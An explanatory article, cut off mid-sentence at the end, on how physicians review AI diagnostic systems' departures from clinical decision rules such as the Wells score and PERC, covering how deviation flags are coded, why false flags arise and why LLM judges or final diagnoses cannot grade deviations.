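# Physician review of AI deviations from clinical decision rules: telling valid alternative diagnostic pathways from errors

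## What clinical decision rules prescribe and how an AI system departs from them

A clinical decision rule is a tested set of findings, scores or thresholds that tells a clinician which diagnostic step to take next. Emergency doctors use such rules to decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray, or whether a child with a head injury needs a scan. AI systems now order tests and make diagnoses for the same kinds of problem, and they sometimes depart from the rule. A deviation is any difference between the steps the system took and the steps the rule prescribes for that patient. A program can detect many deviations and report each one as a flag. Deciding whether a deviation was a mistake requires medical judgment, so a reviewing physician, a doctor who is not treating the patient, makes that decision.

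Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that lodges in the arteries of the lung, shows why doctors want decision rules. The clot can be fatal, but its symptoms, mostly breathlessness and chest pain, usually have another cause. The standard test, a CT scan of the lung arteries, exposes the patient to radiation and injected contrast dye. Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, followed 8,138 patients whom emergency doctors had tested for a clot. Only 6.9% were found to have one, in the lungs or the deep veins, within 45 days. In 80% of cases, the doctor thought another diagnosis was more likely when ordering the test.

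### How researchers build a rule

Stiell and Wells (1999), in *Methodologic Standards for the Development of Clinical Decision Rules in Emergency Medicine*, define a decision rule as a tool that comes from original research and combines three or more variables. (This is G. A. Wells, not the Philip Wells of the Wells score below.) Researchers record many findings for patients whose outcome they know, then use statistics, usually regression, to select the few findings that predict the disease and give each a weight. The weights often become points on a score. This stage is called derivation. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, put a rule that has only been derived at the lowest level of evidence and consider it unfit for use on patients in almost all settings.

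Researchers next validate the rule by applying it to new patients, ideally at several hospitals, and counting how often it is wrong. Stiell and Wells warn that many rules perform poorly at this stage. The first analysis may have fitted chance patterns in the original patients' data (overfitting), or the disease may be more common in the new group. In an impact analysis, researchers then check whether doctors who use the rule give better or cheaper care.

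Cowley and colleagues also relay a distinction between rules that only estimate a probability and rules that also prescribe a step based on the result, such as a scan above a certain score. An AI system can deviate only where a rule prescribes a step, so this distinction matters when counting deviations.

A professional body writes a guideline, largely by consensus, to cover a whole condition, and the guideline may contain several decision rules along with exceptions to them. The current American one for lung clots, *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, Pugliese and colleagues, 2026), comes from ten professional bodies and covers everything from the first assessment to follow-up. Part of it concerns D-dimer, a blood test for fragments that a dissolving clot releases. De Wit's (2026) summary, *Top Take-Home Messages for the Emergency Physician*,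 opens with a D-dimer threshold that rises with the patient's age, then gives separate criteria for pregnant patients. A program that encodes one rule with one fixed threshold omits these variations.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the accepted miss rate

The study by Kline and colleagues, which tested the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC), illustrates the accuracy terms with numbers. PERC is a list of eight yes-or-no questions on topics such as age, pulse and oxygen saturation. If the doctor puts the chance of a clot below 15% and answers "no" to all eight, PERC supports leaving the patient untested. Of the 8,138 patients, 561 had a clot and 56 others died of any cause, so 617 had the outcome the study counted. PERC combined with the doctor's low suspicion would have cleared 1,666 patients, including 16 of the 617.

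Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the rule catches. Here PERC caught 601 of 617, or 97.4%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the rule correctly clears. PERC cleared 1,650 of 7,521, or 21.9%.

A more practical measure is the miss rate, the share of patients cleared by the rule who had the outcome after all. It was 16 of 1,666, or 1.0%. It is easy to confuse with the 2.6% of affected patients whom the rule cleared, which is 100% minus the sensitivity. The miss rate also depends on how common the disease is. Kline and colleagues calculated that the eight questions alone, without the doctor's prior suspicion, would keep it below 1% only where fewer than 6% of patients have a clot.

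No practical rule gets the miss rate to zero, so researchers decide beforehand how much they will accept, and for pulmonary embolism they have set limits from 1% to 3%. Kline and colleagues chose 2% because they estimated that testing patients below that risk does no good on balance. Wells, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Excluding Pulmonary Embolism at the Bedside without Diagnostic Imaging*, planned their study of 930 Canadian patients around 1%. The Christopher Study, a Dutch study of 3,306 patients that Tick (2008) reprints in *Diagnosis of venous thrombosis and the post-thrombotic syndrome*, used 2.7%. Righini, Van Es and colleagues (2014), in *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism*, allowed 3% because doctors miss about that many after a normal angiogram, an older and more invasive test. All four limits apply to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval,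 so the observed rate had to be well below them. A reviewing physician who calls an omission "safe" is also relying on a limit like these, whether or not they state it.

### Rules that work in one direction

Carmelli, Grock and colleagues (2018) call PERC a one-way rule in *The Nitty-Gritty of Clinical Decision Rules*. A patient who meets all the criteria can go without testing, but PERC makes no recommendation for a patient who fails one, so the doctor has to decide on other grounds. Everyone aged 50 or over fails on age alone, and it would be absurd to test all of them for a clot whenever they have chest pain.

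A two-way rule gives advice whether or not the patient meets its criteria. Under the PECARN rule for head injuries in children, which Carmelli and colleagues use as an example, a child who meets the criteria should generally have a scan, and a child who doesn't should generally not.

Mistaking one type of rule for the other produces false deviations. If a program treats a failed PERC as an order for a D-dimer test, it will flag an AI system that skips the test in a 60-year-old whose chest pain plainly comes from a pulled muscle, even though no rule prescribed the test. The same mistake can also affect patient care. Green (2013), in *When do clinical decision rules improve patient care?*, estimated that a new rule for abdominal injuries might cut CT scans by up to 11% where committed clinicians apply it as a one-way rule, and warned that it could increase them elsewhere.

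Carmelli and colleagues call the word "rule" a misnomer because clinical decision rules should supplement a doctor's judgment and were never meant to be absolute. On that view, the designers expected some deviation.

### Departures by doctors and by AI systems

Doctors deviate from clinical decision rules, and doing so can help or harm patients. In the study by Wells and colleagues at four hospitals, 92 patients had fewer tests than the algorithm required. Four of the five clots found during follow-up occurred in these patients, while the other 88 had no confirmed clot. Seven patients were diagnosed because of tests beyond those the algorithm required. Two of the seven had a low score and a negative D-dimer, so a doctor who followed the algorithm exactly would have sent them home with a clot in the lung. These counts are too small to estimate how often deviating helps or harms.

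AI systems for diagnosis typically run as a loop around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. At each turn the model reads and interprets what is known so far, then either requests one more piece of information or commits to a diagnosis. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test environment of this kind from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain. The system begins with the triage record and the history on arrival. It can then request an examination, a heart tracing, a blood test or a scan. Each request returns the patient's recorded result and adds its price to a running bill. The system can stop at any point and must stop by the twentieth step. Other designs split up the work. MAI-DxO, as Wu and colleagues describe it, simulates a panel of physicians that keeps a list of possible diagnoses and selects cost-effective tests.

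Such a loop does not require the model to follow any particular decision rule. Its training text will have included rules, but also later revisions of them, rival rules and arguments for making exceptions. The model can skip a prescribed step, add one, replace one or change the order. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turned 55 decision trees from American cancer guidelines into multiple-choice questions and found that language models, including medically trained ones, often chose a different step from the guideline's. Newer models have since replaced the 25 tested. The paper also notes that the trees set out broad strategies and do not tailor advice to individuals. A departure from them may therefore suit a particular patient better.

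Some departures are plainly dangerous. The ten models that Wu and colleagues tested, all openly downloadable and small compared with the leading commercial systems, missed between 24% and 45% of time-critical diagnoses. Models repeatedly decided a case on a single test value. For example, once a heart attack seemed excluded, they failed to order the CT scan that could have shown a clot. Yet the model that was most accurate on written records spent a median of $105 per patient, less than a third of what any other model spent, so a short work-up is weak evidence of a bad one.

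### One patient, one flag, three routes

A hypothetical 72-year-old patient comes to an emergency department with a suspected pulmonary embolism. The patient has a heart rate of 104 beats per minute, normal oxygen saturation and poor kidney function. The doctor thinks another diagnosis is more likely. The first step is to calculate the Wells score. Its seven items and their points are listed below as Wells and colleagues published them.

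| Item | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and symptoms of a deep vein clot in the leg | 3.0 | 0 |
| Pulmonary embolism as likely as, or more likely than, another diagnosis | 3.0 | 0 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Three or more days of bed rest, or surgery in the past four weeks | 1.5 | 0 |
| Previous clot in a deep vein or the lung | 1.5 | 0 |
| Coughing up blood | 1.0 | 0 |
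| Cancer (under treatment, treated within six months, or palliative) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.5 |

A total of 1.5 is "low" on the original three-level scale (below 2) and "unlikely" on the later two-level scale (4 or less). The result depends heavily on the second item, which the original paper did not strictly define. If the doctor had thought a clot was the most likely explanation, the total would be 4.5, and the patient would go to CT without a D-dimer test. The original version awards the item's three points even when a clot and another diagnosis are equally likely, while the versions in the Christopher Study and in Righini and colleagues award them only when the alternative is less likely.

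An "unlikely" patient next has a D-dimer test. Wells and colleagues used an assay that gave only a positive or negative result. The Christopher Study used a measured concentration with a cut-off of 500 µg/L and sent every "unlikely" patient above it to CT. The hospital's coded rule is similar, ordering a CT scan for a patient with a Wells score of 4 or less and a D-dimer of 500 or more. The Christopher Study counts a value of exactly 500 as normal, but the coded rule follows Righini and colleagues in counting it as positive. This patient's D-dimer is 650, so the rule prescribes a scan. That prescription has solid support from the Christopher Study, in which 23.2% of "unlikely" patients with a raised D-dimer had a clot, although that figure pools values just over the cut-off with very high ones.

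Now three AI systems work up this patient, and none of them orders the CT.

Route A applies an age-adjusted cut-off. D-dimer tends to rise with age, so Righini and colleagues tested a cut-off of 10 times the patient's age for everyone aged 50 or over, at 19 hospitals. At age 72, the cut-off is 720. The patient's D-dimer of 650 is below that, so the system stops.

Route B replaces the CT with a ventilation-perfusion scan, which compares airflow and blood flow in the lungs and needs no contrast dye. The system cites the patient's kidneys as the reason. Wells and colleagues used this scan as their standard imaging, and the Sheffield pathway in *Pathways for outpatient management of venous thromboembolism in a UK centre* reserves a version of it for patients with significant kidney dysfunction.

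Route C stops because the oxygen saturation is normal. The Wells score does not include oxygen saturation. It is one of the eight PERC criteria, but this patient fails PERC on age and pulse, and failing PERC does not rule out pulmonary embolism or require a test.

The patient's kidney function affects more than Route B. Both the Christopher Study and Righini and colleagues excluded patients whose creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, was below 30 mL a minute. If this patient's clearance is below that, neither study tested its cut-off on comparable patients.

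A program that checks the orders against the coded rule will flag all three routes identically, because in each the D-dimer was 650, the rule prescribed CT and no CT was ordered. Each route might be an error, meaning a deviation that was not clinically defensible on the evidence available when the system made it. It might also be a valid alternative, which was defensible on that evidence, or even a more efficient alternative, which reaches an equally safe answer with fewer tests or less cost, delay or harm. The reviewing physician has to decide which description fits each route and give reasons.

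## Turning a rule into checks that flag deviations

A program that flags deviations needs the rule as runnable logic, the patient's facts, and a log of what the AI system ordered and when. To build one, developers choose the rule and its version, write it as logic, map each input to the medical record, align the AI's steps with the prescribed ones, and report the differences as flags. Much of the earlier work on these methods was done to audit doctors. *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement* (Hoang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies that turned guidelines or hospital care pathways into computable form, 14 of which measured adherence. More than half of the 24 were conference papers, and the review did not appraise the studies' quality, so it is more useful for learning which methods exist than for judging their accuracy.

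### Choosing the version and writing the logic

A check should compare the AI system's decision with the version of the rule in force when the system made it. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes a Color Health system that lists the tests a new cancer patient still needs. The system keeps every released version of each guideline's logic, so a later audit can apply the one in use at the time. A hospital can also give its own policy priority over the national guideline where the two conflict.

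Clinical guidance goes out of date quickly. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 contents of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors. Of the 283 US topics that had changed, 140 contained a substantive clinical update.

A decision tree suits a rule that leads through a series of questions to a single next step. Event-condition-action statements suit a rule that a new result can trigger at any moment. An example is "when a D-dimer result arrives (event), if the Wells score is 4 or less and the result is 500 or more (condition), order a CT (action)." In their review, Hoang and colleagues found that checking records against statements like this was the most common way to measure adherence. Computable rules can also include time limits. The review describes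 work by Yan and colleagues, who encoded a 30-minute interval between intravenous antibiotics and a caesarean delivery.

As pseudocode, the hospital's pulmonary embolism rule could look like this:

```
RULE: suspected pulmonary embolism (version in force on visit date)

IF patient is pregnant               -> outside this rule

low  = points for all Wells items answered "yes"
high = low + points for all Wells items answered "unknown"

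IF low <= 4 AND high > 4             -> undetermined, ask a person
IF low > 4                           -> prescribe CT
IF high <= 4 AND no D-dimer result   -> prescribe D-dimer
IF high <= 4 AND D-dimer >= 500      -> prescribe CT
IF high <= 4 AND D-dimer < 500       -> prescribe stop
```

For the 72-year-old patient, both totals are 1.5 and the D-dimer is 650, so the output is CT. The second total handles missing answers. If an unknown item could raise a patient's total above the cut-off, the program reports the result as undetermined, which is better than a guess.

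A language model can draft such logic from a guideline's text, but someone has to check the draft against the source. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to convert guidelines on headache, low back pain and prostate cancer into decision trees. The model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient must meet (migraine, for example, requires two of three features). One such miscount can falsely flag every patient at the boundary. The model also sometimes merged related assessments, and it handled time conditions, such as symptoms that last beyond a certain number of weeks, less precisely than clinical findings.

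### Letting code run the rule

Once the rule's logic is written out, ordinary code should run it. Lu, Guo and colleagues tested this in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) with MedDEx, a system in which a language model reads the patient's record and code then applies the guideline. The task was to decide which of nine treatment scenarios applied to a patient with lung cancer. Given the same patient facts and cancer stage, the code agreed with the reference answer in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for the best language-model run, which had the guideline's entry rules copied into its prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples cut agreement to 35.4%.

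This comparison has two limitations. Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the gap may be narrower for a strong model. The reference answers also came from clinicians' treatment plans, which a keyword program sorted into scenarios, so some of the code's 20% disagreement may come from clinicians who departed from the guideline. More generally, code helps only as far as the rule determines the answer. On questions from the cancer trees of Li and colleagues, MedDEx beat the best alternative by less than half a point, because several options often remained after the code had run.

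The quality of the inputs made a bigger difference. When MedDEx worked out the cancer stage itself, its scenario choice matched the reference in 67.0% of cases. Agreement fell to 24.7% when the same code was given a free-text patient summary and a stage predicted by the language model instead of structured fields.

### Mapping inputs to the record

Age, heart rate and D-dimer are usually in structured fields, but some Wells items, such as recent bed rest or a previous clot, may appear only in a doctor's notes. Al-Dajani and colleagues turned each input into a plain question for a language model. The model answered "yes", "no" or "unknown" and cited the sentences it relied on, so a reviewer can check each answer in seconds.

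The system produced 12,532 answers for 100 patients with breast or colon cancer, each processed at two points in their care. A physician made valid corrections to 1.3% of the answers. That physician worked for Color Health and saw the system's answer before judging it, so the true error rate could be higher. At a 1.3% error rate, a rule with eight inputs, such as the seven Wells items and a D-dimer, would have at least one wrong input in about 10% of cases if errors were independent. Only some of those wrong inputs would change the step the rule prescribes.

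### Aligning the steps and naming the flag

If both sides use order codes, the program can match the AI system's steps to the prescribed ones directly. Free text needs a looser method. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's decisions, to score how well each step taken matched each prescribed step, from 0 to 1. An algorithm called dynamic time warping then paired up the two sequences. It keeps both in order, lets one step pair with several, and finds the pairing with the least total mismatch. The final score is the average mismatch over the K pairs:

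cost = (1/K) × Σ (1 − match score of each pair)

Suppose the prescribed steps are Wells score, D-dimer and CT. An AI system that stops after the D-dimer matches the first two steps. The CT then has to pair with the D-dimer, which scores a match of 0, so the cost is (0 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.33. A system that orders a ventilation-perfusion scan instead of the CT also gets 0.33 if the judge scores that pair 0. In a study of 200 pairs of pathways, this cost picked the same pathway as human annotators 90% of the time, which is also how often the two annotators agreed with each other. The cost works as a measure of distance from the rule, but it doesn't show which steps differed and how, which a reviewing physician needs to know.

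The program should therefore keep the pairs and give each mismatch a type.

| Type of flag | What the program detects | Example for the 72-year-old patient |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted step | A prescribed step is missing, but later steps follow | CT ordered without a D-dimer |
| Added step | A step has no counterpart in the rule | Leg ultrasound as well as CT |
| Substituted test | A different test stands where the prescribed one should | Ventilation-perfusion scan for CT (Route B) |
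| Changed order | All steps are present in a different sequence | CT ordered before the D-dimer result arrives |
| Different threshold | The same test, but another cut-off | D-dimer limit of 720 in place of 500 (Route A) |
| Early stop | The work-up ends before the rule does | No further test because oxygen saturation is normal (Route C) |

The orders alone don't always show the type of deviation. A program can recognise Route B as a substitution only if someone has listed the two scans as tests for the same purpose. Routes A and C both end after the D-dimer, so a program needs the AI system's stated reason to tell them apart. If the log contains no reason, "early stop" is the accurate label for both. Reporting an early stop only once also makes sense, because a separate flag for every later step would inflate the count.

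Some studies in the review by Hoang and colleagues assign a weight to each type of deviation and combine the weighted deviations into a single score. An index by Zema and colleagues gives missing documentation the lowest weight and weights additions, omissions and changes of sequence or duration equally. These weights are the same for every patient. Most models in the review did not consider other illnesses or the clinician's reasons, and it remained largely unresolved whether a detected deviation was warranted.

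### How many flags to expect

Language models often depart from guideline trees, so reviewers have many deviations to check. In 2025 tests by Li and colleagues, the best of 25 models, GPT-4.1, chose the tree's next step in 64.4% of questions. When the prompt included the tree, the best score was 78.3%.

Newer results depend heavily on how much information the model has to gather itself. Chen and colleagues gave the guideline text to 16 models, including several released since the 2025 tests. When the models also received the whole case at once, the best reached the right final decision 75.8% of the time. When they had to ask for the facts one question at a time, which is closer to how an AI system works up a patient, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 45.4% of the time. Even a correct decision could follow a path with several deviations, and in one example from the same model, the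 path omitted a step, repeated another, skipped ahead and reversed the order.

Bergamaschi and colleagues report the highest figures. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced an adherent plan in 83.1% of 3,200 scenarios without help, and in 96.2% when its prompt included the relevant extract from the reference work. However, their scale gives full marks to a clinically appropriate alternative, such as an equivalent drug from the same class. A flagging program would report that alternative as a deviation, so a hospital should expect it to flag more than 17 plans per 100 from a system that scores 83.1%.

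### Where false flags come from

A false flag, which reports a deviation that did not happen, may occur because the program has filled in a missing fact. In *CDR-Agent*, Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) wrote Python code for 15 rules for injured patients. Their code for the NEXUS criteria, which help doctors decide whether to image an injured neck, checks for five findings and assumes the patient doesn't have any finding the record leaves out. They chose this default for automated testing, to keep a language model from inventing values that lead to unnecessary scans, and suggested that clinicians supply the missing facts in practice.

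A checker that treats unmentioned findings as absent makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose a patient has neck tenderness that the notes fail to mention. If the AI system had a nurse examine the patient's neck and then ordered a scan, the checker wrongly reports an added step. If the system skipped the scan, the checker misses a real deviation. An "unknown" value avoids both mistakes, provided the program uses it. The Color Health system marked one patient as postmenopausal, rather than unknown, because she was over 50, although the record did not settle the question.

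A checker that uses an outdated rule can produce many false flags. If the hospital adopts the age-adjusted D-dimer cut-off but the checker still uses 500, it will flag the AI system every time it correctly stops testing an "unlikely" patient over 50 whose result falls between the two cut-offs. The AI system may also be the one that is out of date. Bergamaschi and colleagues put superseded guidance into the prompts of seven Gemini models, and every model followed the current advice less often than it had with no guidance. Each flag should therefore include the version and date of the rule behind it, so that a reviewer can see whether the checker or the AI system was out of date.

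Timing is hard to check because notes describe it loosely. The Wells score gives 1.5 points for surgery in the past four weeks, and "hip operation last month" could mean more or less than four weeks ago. For a patient who already has 3 points, those 1.5 points change the prescribed test from a D-dimer to a CT. Date errors made up 36.6% of the valid corrections to inputs in the Color Health study, and 47.2% of the corrections to the recommended tests. In one case the system treated a 56-year-old as older than 65. Al-Dajani and colleagues plan to move date calculations into ordinary code. Checks on the order of steps can also fail. If a doctor writes up an examination hours after doing it, a program that relies on the time of the note will wrongly report that the order changed.

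Language models can also misread negative statements. When Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o work through their headache tree, it tended to refer patients even when all warning signs were recorded as absent. On headache cases that met none of the criteria, it had an F1 score of 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and wrongly assigned cases. It scored 1.00 on prostate cancer cases that met none of the criteria, but there were only five of these, and they depended mostly on laboratory values. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a checker that relies on any language model to read notes needs to be tested for this error.

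Better data cannot settle an input that is a judgment, such as the Wells item on whether pulmonary embolism is the most likely diagnosis. A "yes" raises the 72-year-old's score from 1.5 to 4.5 points, and the rule then calls for going straight to CT. An AI system that starts with a D-dimer has therefore deviated from the rule only if the answer is "yes".

Flags also depend on whose answer the program uses. If it uses the AI system's, a system that underestimates the chance of a clot lowers the patient's score and avoids a flag. If it uses the treating clinician's, it flags a difference of opinion about one item as a failure to follow the rule. The program can run the rule with both answers and, if the resulting recommendations differ, mark the flag as dependent on that item.

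### Testing the checker on known cases

The first tests can be run without patients. Bergamaschi and colleagues used software to check their extracted trees for loops, empty fields, duplicate entries and endpoints without a treatment plan before generating any scenarios. A separate check compared each tree with the source text and flagged any clinical logic missing from the source.

The next step is to invent cases with known answers. Each path through the rule needs at least one case, and each cut-off needs several around it. For the pulmonary embolism rule, these would have D-dimers of 499, 500 and 501, and Wells scores of 4 and 4.5. Other cases should leave out each input in turn, or state that a finding is absent. The set should also include one deliberate deviation of each type in the table, and cases that follow the rule exactly.

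The team then uses real records to test whether the program reads inputs correctly. A physician should answer the rule's questions from the chart before seeing the program's answers, which avoids the weakness in the Color Health study. The team can then report how many compliant cases the program flagged and how many real deviations it missed. Small samples leave these rates uncertain. If the program flags none of 100 compliant cases, its true false-flag rate could still be about 3%.

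Lu and colleagues froze their rule code before evaluating it, and a hospital should do the same before the review begins. The hospital should rerun the whole test set after any later change to the rule, the record system or the format of the AI system's log.

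## Why a flag cannot be graded automatically

Even if the checker has passed all its tests and every flag marks a real departure from the rule, the hospital still doesn't know which departures were errors, and it may have hundreds to sort. A second program that graded the flags would save physicians a great deal of time, but it would need the AI system's reason for leaving the rule, the result its chosen route would have produced, and a measure of how much harm the patient could have suffered. Medical records often lack the reason and the result. Guidelines, final diagnoses and LLM judges can each substitute for a physician's judgment of harm, but all three differ from that judgment often enough to matter.

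### Reasons missing from the coded data

Hospitals met this problem when they began using software to score doctors. A quality measure specifies a treatment that patients with a given condition should receive. The software counts a failure for each patient who doesn't receive it, unless the coded fields of the record contain an exception, such as an allergy to the drug.

In a 2011 study, researchers applied four drug measures of this kind to 47,075 patients with coronary artery disease at five medical practices. Reviewers read 592 randomly chosen records that the software had reported as failures. In 74.6% of these records, they found either an exception that the software had missed or a prescription for the supposedly missing drug. A program that graded every unexplained deviation as an error would have been wrong in about three-quarters of these cases.

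The software was much more accurate when it reported an exception. Reviewers confirmed 92.6% of the 538 reported exceptions they checked, so a coded reason was usually real. A missing code was only weak evidence that no reason existed. Persell and colleagues reported in 2010 that peer reviewers considered about 94% of physicians' recorded exceptions appropriate.

These figures come from drug prescriptions, and the 2011 study used records from 2006 and 2007, so the 74.6% does not apply to diagnostic flags. The reviewers found the missing exceptions by reading the record, which is easier now that a language model can read the same kind of notes, as the Color Health system does. But neither a reviewer nor a model can recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

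An AI system can log its reason, as Route B's did when it cited the 72-year-old's impaired kidneys. A program can confirm the impairment by looking up the creatinine clearance. It must then determine whether the impairment justified a different scan, but the hospital's coded rule has no exception for kidney function. Developers could add one, but they can only code exceptions for reasons that someone has foreseen.

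### Tests that nobody ordered

Hospitals can evaluate an AI system by replaying old cases. But the system may order a test that the original doctors never ordered, and the record will have no result for it. If the 72-year-old's doctors followed the rule and ordered a CT, nobody knows what Route B's ventilation-perfusion scan would have shown.

Microsoft researchers encountered this problem when they built a benchmark from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the benchmark, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a physician or an AI system starts with a short summary of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper has access to the full case file and answers each request. In early trials, the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available" to many requests because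 the published case did not contain the requested details or tests.

From that answer, whoever was working on the case could infer that the original doctors had not pursued this line of inquiry and that it was probably a dead end. Nori and colleagues found that this discouraged valid alternative routes to the diagnosis, which reviewers of deviations most need to see.

The modified Gatekeeper generates a realistic finding whenever the case file has none. The invented number or description fits the rest of the case and is not marked as invented. A system that orders a blood test that is not in the file gets a plausible value and can continue.

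A panel of physicians then reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses, some recorded and some invented. They looked for clues to the diagnosis, results of tests nobody had ordered, interpretations that went beyond the objective result, and decisive findings the Gatekeeper had revealed too early. They flagged eight responses as possible problems but, after discussing them as a group, decided that none had leaked the diagnosis.

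This is good evidence that the invented findings don't give the answer away, but not that they are true, because the tests never took place. The Gatekeeper also has access to the final diagnosis when it invents a result to fit the case. If the diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, it would probably describe a ventilation-perfusion scan that shows a clot, although a real scan might have been inconclusive. Invented findings keep an alternative route open during a simulation, but a program that graded Route B as safe because of this scan would be relying on a result that another language model made up.

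Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, took the opposite approach. (This is a separate paper from the one that compared pathways with dynamic time warping.) In their replays, a test that the hospital never performed returns no result, so no invented evidence enters the case. Raters judge each decision on the evidence available when the system made it. The drawback is that nobody learns what the alternative test would have shown, and a system whose plan depended on that test has to continue without it.

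Another option is to ignore results and count how many of the original doctors' tests the AI system also ordered. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for MIRA, an AI agent that works up emergency patients in a simulated record system. MIRA requested about 51% of the blood tests in the original records, while board-certified physicians who worked through cases under the same conditions requested about 28%. Since experienced doctors left out most of the recorded blood tests, a mismatch with the record is very weak evidence that a decision was wrong.

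### Guideline agreement and the final diagnosis

A deviation from one rule may still agree with a broader guideline, but that agreement may not be enough for software to clear the flag. *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely guideline agreement matched physicians' agreement. This paper is separate from the MedDEx study. Its system chose between two kinds of breathing support for intensive-care patients: high-flow oxygen through the nose and noninvasive ventilation, which usually works through a mask. A language model made each recommendation after reading the patient's data and notes and a summary of the relevant guidelines.

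Three critical-care physicians reviewed a model's recommendations in 20 cases. They found that 19 (95%) matched the guidelines, but overall they agreed with only 13 (65%). They therefore disagreed with at least six recommendations that matched the guidelines. They also identified two cases in which a mistake or omission in the model's explanation could have led to severe harm or death. Since only one recommendation departed from the guidelines, the recommendation in at least one of those two cases must have matched them.

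The physicians' comments explain much of the gap. Some patients had right-sided heart failure, were vomiting blood or had an altered mental state, any of which can make noninvasive ventilation unsafe. The model had not counted these as contraindications. Lu and colleagues had deliberately put little emphasis on contraindications in their instructions, because a doctor often has to assess them at the bedside and the record may not show them. In other cases, either treatment was acceptable. The reviewers also differed from one another, agreeing with 17, 14 and 15 of the recommendations.

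Lu and colleagues chose the 20 cases to be varied and challenging, and the decision was about treatment, where two options are often both reasonable. The 65% is therefore not an estimate of how often physicians reject guideline-based advice in general. The study also used an old language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes in its explanations, but it still could not account for a contraindication that is missing from the record.

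The final diagnosis looks like a firmer standard, because a step the AI system skipped may have been unnecessary if the system still got the right answer. Chen and colleagues designed their audit to test this assumption. They divided 300 cases into checkpoints, moments at which the system must decide using only the evidence known by then. The cases were 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records, and 108 teaching cases from a public benchmark called ASCENT. Seven AI systems worked through the Chinese cases, and four of them also worked through the others.

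This produced 1,289 complete runs, each containing one system's decisions on one case. An LLM judge rated every decision. Raters with clinical backgrounds then rated all the decisions in a sample of 300 runs, with three raters per run, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. Chen and colleagues sampled more heavily from runs the judge considered unsafe or unacceptable, so they weighted the results to represent all the runs. The raters scored potential harm separately from clinical acceptability, and a decision counted as potentially unsafe if the foreseeable harm was moderate or severe.

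Among runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, the table shows the share that included at least one bad decision, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of cases | At least one potentially unsafe decision | At least one clinically unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese teaching hospital | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 24.8% (16.3–36.5) |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 51.0% (34.9–66.9) |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) | 24.3% (18.5–32.0) |

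A system might, for example, plan to discharge an unstable patient on the first day and name the right disease on the third. In the Chinese hospital's cases, omitted time-critical actions were the most common type of failure, at 42.0%. A flagging program reports such omissions as an omitted step or an early stop, and a correct final diagnosis would have cleared many of them.

These rates describe foreseeable harm, and no patient was treated on the systems' advice. They are also rates per run, and runs on the Chinese cases averaged nearly five decisions each, so each run had several chances to include a bad one. Several of the systems were small models, but the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, also made potentially unsafe decisions. It reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, and 35.2% of those successful runs included such a decision. Even a much lower rate would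 rule out using the diagnosis to grade individual deviations.

Route C stopped because the patient's oxygen saturation was normal, which is a bad reason to stop. If this patient's chance of a clot was close to the Christopher Study's 23.2%, a program that graded the route by its outcome would still pass it about three times in four.

A wrong final diagnosis is also weak evidence that a particular step was an error. Ferber and colleagues note that records can omit part of what was known when the patient arrived, so scoring a system against a single recorded diagnosis can misrepresent its performance. MIRA matched the recorded diagnosis in 98.6% of appendicitis cases but only 72.4% of pneumonia cases. Physicians also did comparatively badly on pneumonia, which suggests some of the difficulty lay in the cases or their labels.

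### How LLM judges rate harm

If no fixed standard works, a hospital could ask a language model to weigh each deviation as a physician would. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that they ran on their own servers, as their judge. They gave it the documented diagnosis, the evidence available at the checkpoint and a rubric that physicians had written for the disease. They also instructed it to accept defensible alternatives and not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it.

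They measured its agreement with the physician-settled ratings using kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The judge's kappa was 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 on whether a decision was clinically unacceptable, and 0.21 on whether it was potentially unsafe. The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physicians' ratings.

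The two percentages and the kappa of 0.21 are enough to work out how the ratings overlapped. Per 1,000 decisions, the numbers are approximately these:

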